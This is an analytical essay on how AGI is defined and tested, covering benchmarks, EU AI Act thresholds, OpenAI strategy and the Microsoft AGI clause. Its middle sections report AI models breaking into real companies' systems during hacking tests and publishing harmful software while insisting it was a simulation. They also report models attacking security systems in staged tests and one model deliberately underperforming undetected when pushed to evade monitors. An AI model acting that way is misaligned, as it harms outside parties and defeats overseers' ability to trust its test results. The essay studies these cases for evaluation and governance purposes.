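| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 18.1% | 53.6% |

Astra ranks fourth on the general index but first on AutomationBench, which tests office routines. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, but it rises to 0.8 without Astra. OpenAI says it trained Astra for professional environments, which would explain its higher rank at office work. The two tests of paid work rank the four models they share in the same order, so a test of similar work may be a better guide than a broad average. With only four or five models, though, any of these results could be due to chance.

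Even a test in the right field can mislead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch's general index puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, but Epoch's software engineering index puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164. OpenAI's table has Astra ahead on all five coding tests for which it lists both models. In November, Kan and colleagues ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their own test but called it bad at software engineering. A software company could use any of these rankings to narrow its choice to two or three models, but it would have to try them on its own code to choose between them.

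## Risks that product tests can miss

The main safety objection to judging models only by their products is that a general-purpose model has all its abilities in every product, including dangerous ones that the product never uses. A software company that tries three models on its own code will learn which one writes that code best, but it has no reason to test whether any of them could break into a bank's computer systems.

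The developers of the product that reads invoices and prepares payments can measure how often the model pays the wrong supplier, but the model may also be good at finding security flaws, which this test would miss. A customer could ask it to find them, or an outsider could hide instructions to do so in an invoice. The model might also look for flaws unprompted in order to finish a job. The harm it could do depends on the harness. A model that can only read a document and fill in a form can do little harm, but one with a web browser and a command line can do a lot.

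Testing more invoices doesn't rule out misbehaviour that is rare or triggered by an attacker. If a team tests a model on 1,000 invoices and sees no misbehaviour, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 cases in a million invoices. The estimate also applies only to invoices like those in the sample, and an attacker would write an unusual one.

Companies that build products on a model have good reason to test it only for the jobs their own products do. Ten thousand companies could do this without anyone checking whether the model can hack, so somebody else has to test the model as a whole. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticized many proposed rules for ignoring the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Product rules usually take effect when something goes on sale, but a model can do harm before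 then.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test.

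Anthropic then checked about 141,000 of its own test runs. As Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic was running a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that the systems were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

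Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described everything as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

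A customer who tested Sol on office work in July could have measured its skill accurately without seeing any sign of this. Anthropic's pre-release audits for misbehaviour didn't reveal anything so severe either. Anthropic had never run a test with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

The incidents don't show that the products on sale were equally dangerous. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The usual safeguards were also off during the incidents. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly concludes that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But both companies were judging their own products.

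*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) denies that the Hugging Face incident was a story of AI going rogue, and warns that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A company has something to gain from describing its model as frighteningly capable, but Anthropic's account also contains details that would make poor advertising, including a retraction. In July the company said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and in September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

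### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use it. Its best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model isn't given, so the only way for a model to avoid writing any phishing emails is to refuse to write emails at all.

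They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a would-be terrorist might ask are ordinary questions about biotechnology. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any setting.

Their essay is mainly about people who misuse models, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. Nobody was misusing the models in the 2026 incidents, but the setting still mattered a great deal, since Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

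Later experiments show that the model mattered too. OpenAI put two models through the same simulated test, which combined hard tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one kind of misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Each company changed only the model, so the differences must come largely from the models. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation may not predict how they would behave in a real system.

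Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues more sensibly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the product or its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor also want models tested, to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best ones, for instance by checking whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger that it can't fix.

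### Well-scoped systems

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader criticism. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. For example, an inspector can check whether a lift safely carries its maximum load. Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do anything has no such conditions, and that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what it should be used for (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025). They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

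(Much of their paper traces the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement. That is a claim about where the goal came from, and the argument about testing would stand without it.)

Under this approach, developers would no longer have to test for dangerous abilities that a product doesn't need, because they wouldn't build them. For example, a model trained only to read invoices can't break into Hugging Face. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested the relevant kind of exercise. This also supports Gebru and Torres's argument, because a system with no defined limits can always end up in a situation that nobody has tested.

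Limiting a model's scope could have a serious drawback, because the model may be worse at its own job than a general one, as BloombergGPT was at calculations from company reports. A narrow scope also doesn't guarantee safety, since a specialised model for designing proteins could be more dangerous if misused than a general chatbot. Nobody can test everything that a general model might do, but testers can check for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Regulators and companies have mostly taken this approach.

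### General-purpose models in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates broad models without defining AGI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a model is as intelligent as an adult.

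"Significant generality" is about as vague as "AGI", so the European Commission added a numerical threshold. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Commission excludes models that pass this threshold but do only one kind of job, such as forecasting the weather.

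A second threshold, 10²⁵ training operations, is a hundred times higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the data would put the model above it.

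The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or foreseeing that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. These duties include testing the model as an attacker would, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A company that builds an invoice product on the model doesn't take on these duties unless it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing originally used to train it. The law therefore requires the developer to test the whole model, which no individual customer has a reason to do.

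Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. But a better training method can produce the same dangerous ability with fewer operations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the Act requires it to update the threshold when technology changes. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The Act, as amended in July, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

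The break-ins led to the first test of these powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition leaves out models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. That exception seems hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The duties for systemic-risk models, as printed in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, cover risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

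### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some companies have set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The Critical level that Astra reached comes from OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public test of such skills, but it might have seen the flaws used in that test during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on it. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways into both.

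OpenAI acted before it had all this evidence. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after delaying parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. In a test using jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra, at least one of 25 attempts would still succeed about 89% of the time. OpenAI therefore added separate filters and monitoring.

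OpenAI warns that these safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. A team whose product depends on such tasks would have to retest the product with the safeguards on.

A capability test is much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If Astra breaks into a protected browser, it clearly can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with a poor harness. A more troubling possibility is that the model failed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI has little evidence of this happening unless testers ask for it, but the possibility makes a reassuringly low score harder to trust.

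### What the tests can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Product test | The model does a job well enough on cases like those in the sample | Harm from abilities the job doesn't use |
| Training computation | The model is large enough to deserve a closer look | Danger from smaller or more efficient models |
| Dangerous-capability test | The model has a particular dangerous ability | An ability that the testers failed to bring out |
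| Behaviour test | How often the model oversteps its instructions in a staged situation | Overstepping in other situations |
| Safeguard test | Which known attacks the product stops | Attacks that nobody has tried |

A company that buys an invoice product can reasonably run only the first of these tests itself, as long as the model's developer has run the others properly.

OpenAI's 2018 charter treated AGI as a safety threshold at which ordinary commercial behaviour had to change. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The Critical rating required a change in commercial behaviour, while Brockman's AGI claim about Astra did not.

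For hacking, then, a named threshold serves this purpose better than "AGI" did. It is less useful for dangers that nobody has listed, including any that might come from combining several modest abilities. The EU's systemic-risk category partly fills that gap because it covers a model before anyone knows what is dangerous about it.

Thresholds also depend on who applies them. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the evaluation and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin points out that the US government's pre-release review was voluntary, and that the Commission's power to evaluate a model begins only once it is on the market. Neither the US government nor the Commission had to approve Astra before customers could use it.

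## How the choice of goal affects what laboratories build

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad north-star goal. A north-star goal is a distant aim that a whole field uses to set its direction. Their claim is separate from the question of whether AGI is a good safety threshold, because a poor threshold could still be a good goal.

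Their argument is about what researchers should aim for, not whether the choice of goal changes what companies build. In 2025 and 2026, that choice seems to have influenced what companies built less than competition, revenue and a shortage of computing power did.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six obstacles to choosing good goals, which they call "traps". They think talk about AGI makes each one worse, but they don't think AGI created any of them.

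In one trap, called the illusion of consensus, people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. Brockman and Walsh, for example, both discussed whether Astra was AGI but meant different things by the term. Researchers who study privacy and fairness also disagree about what those words mean, but many now treat the disagreement as part of their subject.

A vague goal leads to "supercharging bad science" because it makes it hard to say what result would count against a claim. One team saw evidence of "imagination" in a model that could link objects in a picture to the wider scene. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using such everyday words without asking whether the model's ability corresponds to the human one. Vague goals also make it easier for researchers to present a chance result as one they had predicted. If a team tries 20 useless changes to a model, and each has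 a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's mathematical formula for universal intelligence, for example, makes such a choice by giving the most weight to environments with short descriptions. A nurse and a chess player might want a measure of intelligence to count different things, and neither could prove mathematically that their choice is the right one.

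In a goal lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for reasons that turned out to be misguided. Meanwhile, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that chasing top benchmark scores distorts research in a similar way, and they are somewhat sceptical that even the ARC tests do more good than harm.

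Generality debt is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. A company that launches a general assistant can put off deciding whether the assistant is for doctors or patients, but eventually someone has to decide how it should answer a question about doses. Researchers also put off saying what they mean by "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success on data it was not trained on.

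The last trap, normalised exclusion, is the habit of setting goals without involving the people who will live with the results or who know the subject best. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and technology companies were still struggling with the problem eight years later. Work on AGI also needs so much computing power that only a few large companies can do most of it, so their staff choose the goals for technology that is supposed to serve everyone.

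These examples show that the traps are real, but they are weaker evidence that AGI is to blame, because several, including the photo software, come from ordinary machine learning. To test whether the term makes the traps worse, someone could compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and count how often each group overstates its results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their case is strongest for the illusion of consensus, which the reaction to Astra illustrated a year later.

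### Three remedies and a rival view

They recommend specific goals, many goals, and wider participation in choosing them. A goal such as "Help rural clinics detect tuberculosis from chest X-rays" is specific enough for a doctor to judge whether it is worth doing and for a tester to check whether it has worked. Pursuing many goals would spread computing power more evenly across aims and methods. Wider participation would include users, experts from other fields, the workers who label training data, and people the technology affects.

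The main rival view is that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that someone will avoid the traps while keeping AGI as a goal, and they credit Morris and colleagues with already avoiding one trap, the illusion of consensus. They still prefer their own position, for three reasons.

They argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field behind one large vision, and that such a vision conflicts with having many specific goals. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a single vision is a good idea. It also allows a well-defined AGI to be one goal among many. One laboratory could work towards 100% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed while others worked on tuberculosis.

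Their point about hype is better. They think the term "artificial general intelligence" has acquired so much cultural meaning that careful definitions can't stop people from projecting utopias and disasters onto it, often to support demands for money or power. Brockman and Huang's announcements support this, since neither man used any of the careful definitions. But this is only an argument against the term. A laboratory could pursue the same goal without using it, and "superintelligence" might soon attract the same hype.

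Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that technology should benefit people, and that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it just as much. OpenAI could adopt it without changing anything, since its mission is already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want democratic processes to settle what counts as a benefit, and they point out that established methods can show whether a technology meets people's needs.

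They wouldn't accept product fitness as a replacement without conditions. They object to making economic value the main measure of success and doubt that an emphasis on profit leads to the most useful products. The same objection would apply to a fitness test based on what customers will pay, but a test whose requirements users helped write would be closer to what the paper recommends.

### The case for a distant goal

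Brockman defends concentrating on one goal in a spring 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He says that random vectors (quantities with a direction, such as a step north) add up to zero, but "if you align your vectors, then you can go in a direction".

Uncoordinated effort is slightly more effective than he suggests. If 100 people each push with equal force in a random direction, the combined push is typically about ten times one person's (the square root of 100). If they all push the same way, it is 100 times one person's, so coordination makes the group about ten times as effective, provided the direction is right. But if there are ten equally promising methods and only one works, putting everyone on one method has a 90% chance of failing, while dividing people equally ensures that ten of them work on the right one. The long neglect of deep learning shows that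 this risk is real.

A shared goal doesn't have to mean a shared method, however. Goertzel kept the two apart when he organised the first AGI conferences.

A distant goal can also sustain work that has no market yet. OpenAI began in late 2015 and released ChatGPT, its first mass-market product, almost seven years later. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that there was too little data from robots and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. The company put more of its effort into language models, which at the time handled most requests badly. A manager who judged them by their fitness for products might well have stopped the work.

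This is a good argument for patience, but one success doesn't show how often patience works. People remember OpenAI because its approach succeeded. The distant goal also doesn't have to be AGI. Biologists spent half a century trying to predict the shapes of proteins, and that goal was specific enough for a contest to show when AlphaFold had largely reached it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow for shared goals in some circumstances, such as the response to climate change, but don't think a research field should assume it needs one.

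### OpenAI's "side quests"

In August 2025, when Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", several people welcomed a more practical mood in the industry. Goldman quotes Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, who said that promoters of AGI draw resources away from applications that could help society sooner. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected that Altman was avoiding the term to escape regulation while continuing to build ever more powerful models.

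OpenAI was still spreading its work across many products that autumn. In September it launched the Sora app, which combined a video generator with a social feed, and it was also working on a web browser, hardware and shopping features. Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store but didn't keep its audience, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Former and current staff said the period was confusing, with computing power moving unpredictably between teams.

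The retreat began in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said at a company meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She called Anthropic's success with programmers and businesses a "wake-up call".

OpenAI acted on this later that month by announcing the end of Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app had been using a lot of computing power. The Next Web adds that OpenAI shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT and halted OpenAI for Science, a project to apply its models to research. In April, the heads of Sora and OpenAI for Science announced that they were leaving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special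 projects, including a joint venture to sell software to businesses.

At about the same time, OpenAI renamed Simo's product organisation "AGI Deployment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI was using the term AGI more prominently while it moved towards coding and office work.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, which he was confident would lead to AGI. OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, so it couldn't also support Sora's models. It kept image generation because that ran on the GPT architecture. On this account, the pursuit of AGI was a reason to drop an entertainment app, whereas Symons had expected that pursuit to draw resources away from useful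 work.

The change affected how OpenAI trained its models as well as how it built the harness. Brockman said that OpenAI had always done well in programming competitions but had neglected the "last mile of usability". Unlike tidy competition problems, a company's real code is messy, and a programmer may interrupt the model halfway through. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to find these gaps, collect suitable training data and build practice environments that reproduced these conditions.

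Brockman also mentioned a less deliberate influence, which is how easily a task can be scored. Laboratories have become very good at training models on tasks they can score, starting with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while a poem is much harder to grade. A laboratory that wanted AGI and one that only wanted to sell software might both have begun with code for this reason.

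By August 2026, OpenAI's business revenue had overtaken its consumer revenue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports annualised revenue of about $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic. It quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be" in products and in the first stage of training. eWeek concludes that OpenAI was narrowing its range of products while keeping its broader ambitions, since it was still pursuing its own chips, consumer devices and humanoid robots.

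Reorganisations can be misleading evidence of a laboratory's priorities. OpenAI halted OpenAI for Science, but that same year it released GPT-Rosalind for biologists and used GPT-6 models to design proteins. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

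In November, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team for the second time, saying it was trying to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, but they found that general models, including Astra, could control robots directly. The robotics researchers therefore joined the main research team. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this to mean that OpenAI considered robotics "no longer a special problem".

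### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic built the coding business that alarmed OpenAI while aiming at AGI, which suggests that this goal need not make a company neglect useful products. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he disliked the term "AGI" but expected "powerful AI" as early as 2027. According to Goldman, executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", which some people use to mean that AGI is close and others to mean only that models will keep improving.

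Google DeepMind also pursued both AGI and products. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, said in 2025 that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. In 2026 its researchers published their framework for measuring progress towards AGI, while the company advertised Gemini 4 for financial work.

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to "building full general intelligence", which he said would power its products. That summer, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from its rivals with very large pay offers. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from the same division. The hiring shows that Meta was willing to spend money on this goal, but it doesn't show what the researchers worked on. By November 2026, Meta's Muse models were among the best at Harvey's legal assignments, and some were also among the cheapest.

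Microsoft has gone furthest in applying the word "superintelligence" to particular fields. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that the company's Superintelligence team builds general models and tunes them for specific industries. In October 2026, Microsoft published a page called *Building Medical Superintelligence*. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, a system that was superhuman only in medicine would not be a superintelligence, just as AlphaFold is not. Daniel Saks, chief executive of the AI company Landbase, told Goldman in 2025 that the future lay in domain-specific models rather than one all-knowing AI.

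Microsoft nevertheless began with a general model. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, describes the model, MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that it was better than the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to build it, since it had long relied on OpenAI's models for its products and wanted to rely on them less.

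### Work with no outside customer

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is harder to explain as a response to customers. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern goal has a date and a fairly clear definition, so it is much more specific than AGI.

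OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached the intern goal on time, by its own measurements. In August, its coding agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

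Anthropic has pursued a similar aim. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers. The problem matters for controlling future systems more capable than their human supervisors, but few customers would pay for a solution today.

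OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a measure of progress that has little to do with either AGI or products. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and recommended measuring progress by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next pieces of text. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". It is easy to calculate on a fixed collection of text, but it can't show whether a model will prepare an invoice correctly.

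### Goals, competition and money

Most of OpenAI's decisions have one explanation that involves AGI and another that doesn't.

| Decision | Explanation that involves AGI | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ending Sora | The GPT models were a better path to AGI | Sora used a lot of computing power and earned little |
| Training for real-world coding | Further progress needed experience of real work | Anthropic was winning programmers and businesses |
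| Disbanding the robotics team in 2026 | A general model could control robots | OpenAI was cutting costs before a possible stock market listing |
| Automating AI research | Faster research would bring AGI sooner | The same agents make staff more productive and improve a product that OpenAI sells |

The timing is evidence against the idea that OpenAI became more practical because it lost interest in AGI. Its work on real-world coding began around the middle of 2025, before Altman dismissed the term in August. The Sora app came out afterwards, and the big cuts came only in March 2026, when Simo was warning staff about Anthropic. OpenAI still hadn't given up on AGI by then. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the cuts to scarce computing power and a possible stock market listing. Evans (2026) thinks the abandoned projects were attempts to find something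 more durable to sell than a model that rivals could match, which would make them a response to competition too.

The goal may still have influenced which projects OpenAI kept. The company ended video generation, which needed a separate kind of model, and kept image generation, which didn't. That choice fits the goal of building a single general model, but a company that cared only about customers would probably have made it too, because image generation was very popular in ChatGPT while Sora, the video product, had lost its audience.

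A rule change at OpenAI in August 2026 is an example of clearer evidence of cause and effect. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra because of its hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59%, while other models' use rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total. Researchers' priorities changed within days, although the company's long-term goal stayed the same. To test the effect of changing a goal in the same way, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each project received before and after the change.

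The best evidence that the goal itself mattered comes from 2020, when OpenAI closed its first robotics team. Zaremba's explanation, though given afterwards, was that language models offered a quicker path to AGI. This is fairly believable because OpenAI had no chatbot business to protect at the time. In 2026 OpenAI again moved people from robotics to general models and gave a similar reason, but by then it was also reportedly making an operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter.

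## How definitions of AGI affect contracts and investment

With losses on that scale, OpenAI depends on its partners and investors. Its most important partner has been Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in it. For almost seven years, the companies' agreement tied some of their rights to the arrival of AGI.

The definition of AGI seems to have mattered more in that contract than in OpenAI's laboratories. Under the final version of the clause, a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have ended its duty to share revenue with Microsoft, saving it about $8 billion a year at its August 2026 revenue. The definition also matters to investors, because even a small chance of AGI can make a huge investment look worthwhile, and that chance depends on what counts as AGI.

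### From OpenAI's board to an expert panel

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement from that July, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion and supplied computing power. Microsoft's rights would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

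The terms then changed several times:

| Date | How the companies would establish AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft has no commercial rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of new revenue and its access to research methods |
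| 27 April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing |

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

With an early declaration of AGI, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable system for itself, so Microsoft would have wanted the declaration to come as late as possible. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait, since it still needed Microsoft's money and computers. The board's power to declare AGI was probably most useful as a threat during negotiations.

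The 2023 agreement made that threat much weaker. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which totaled about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the earlier definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

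The figure came from a limit on how much early investors could earn. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 put Microsoft's target return at $92 billion, rising with inflation plus 20% a year from 2025. Four 20% increases alone would take it to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold rose with the amount investors could earn, OpenAI would have had to meet a higher threshold each year.

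A test based on profits favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test still left room for argument, although it looks more objective than the charter's definition. The documents required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have claimed that a new system would earn $100 billion over the next decade, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast. The test also had little to do with intelligence, since a company can earn that much without AGI, as Marcus's iPhone example suggests, and a highly intelligent system that OpenAI gave away might never have qualified.

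Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that its access to OpenAI's technology and the revenue sharing would continue through 2030, when the contract ended. Under those terms, OpenAI had less to gain from declaring AGI as that date approached, and little to gain from declaring it afterward.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a declaration of AGI would no longer count until a panel of independent experts had verified it (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue sharing. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

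Microsoft now had much less to lose from an early declaration of AGI, but the amount was still large. OpenAI was paying it about 20% of revenue, which comes to $8 billion a year on revenue of $40 billion. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would have offset roughly $2 billion of that loss, leaving a net loss of about $6 billion a year.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. A panel settles who decides, which is useful when two parties have opposite interests. Its members still need a definition, and with billions of dollars at stake, the losing side would have had a strong incentive to challenge the one they chose.

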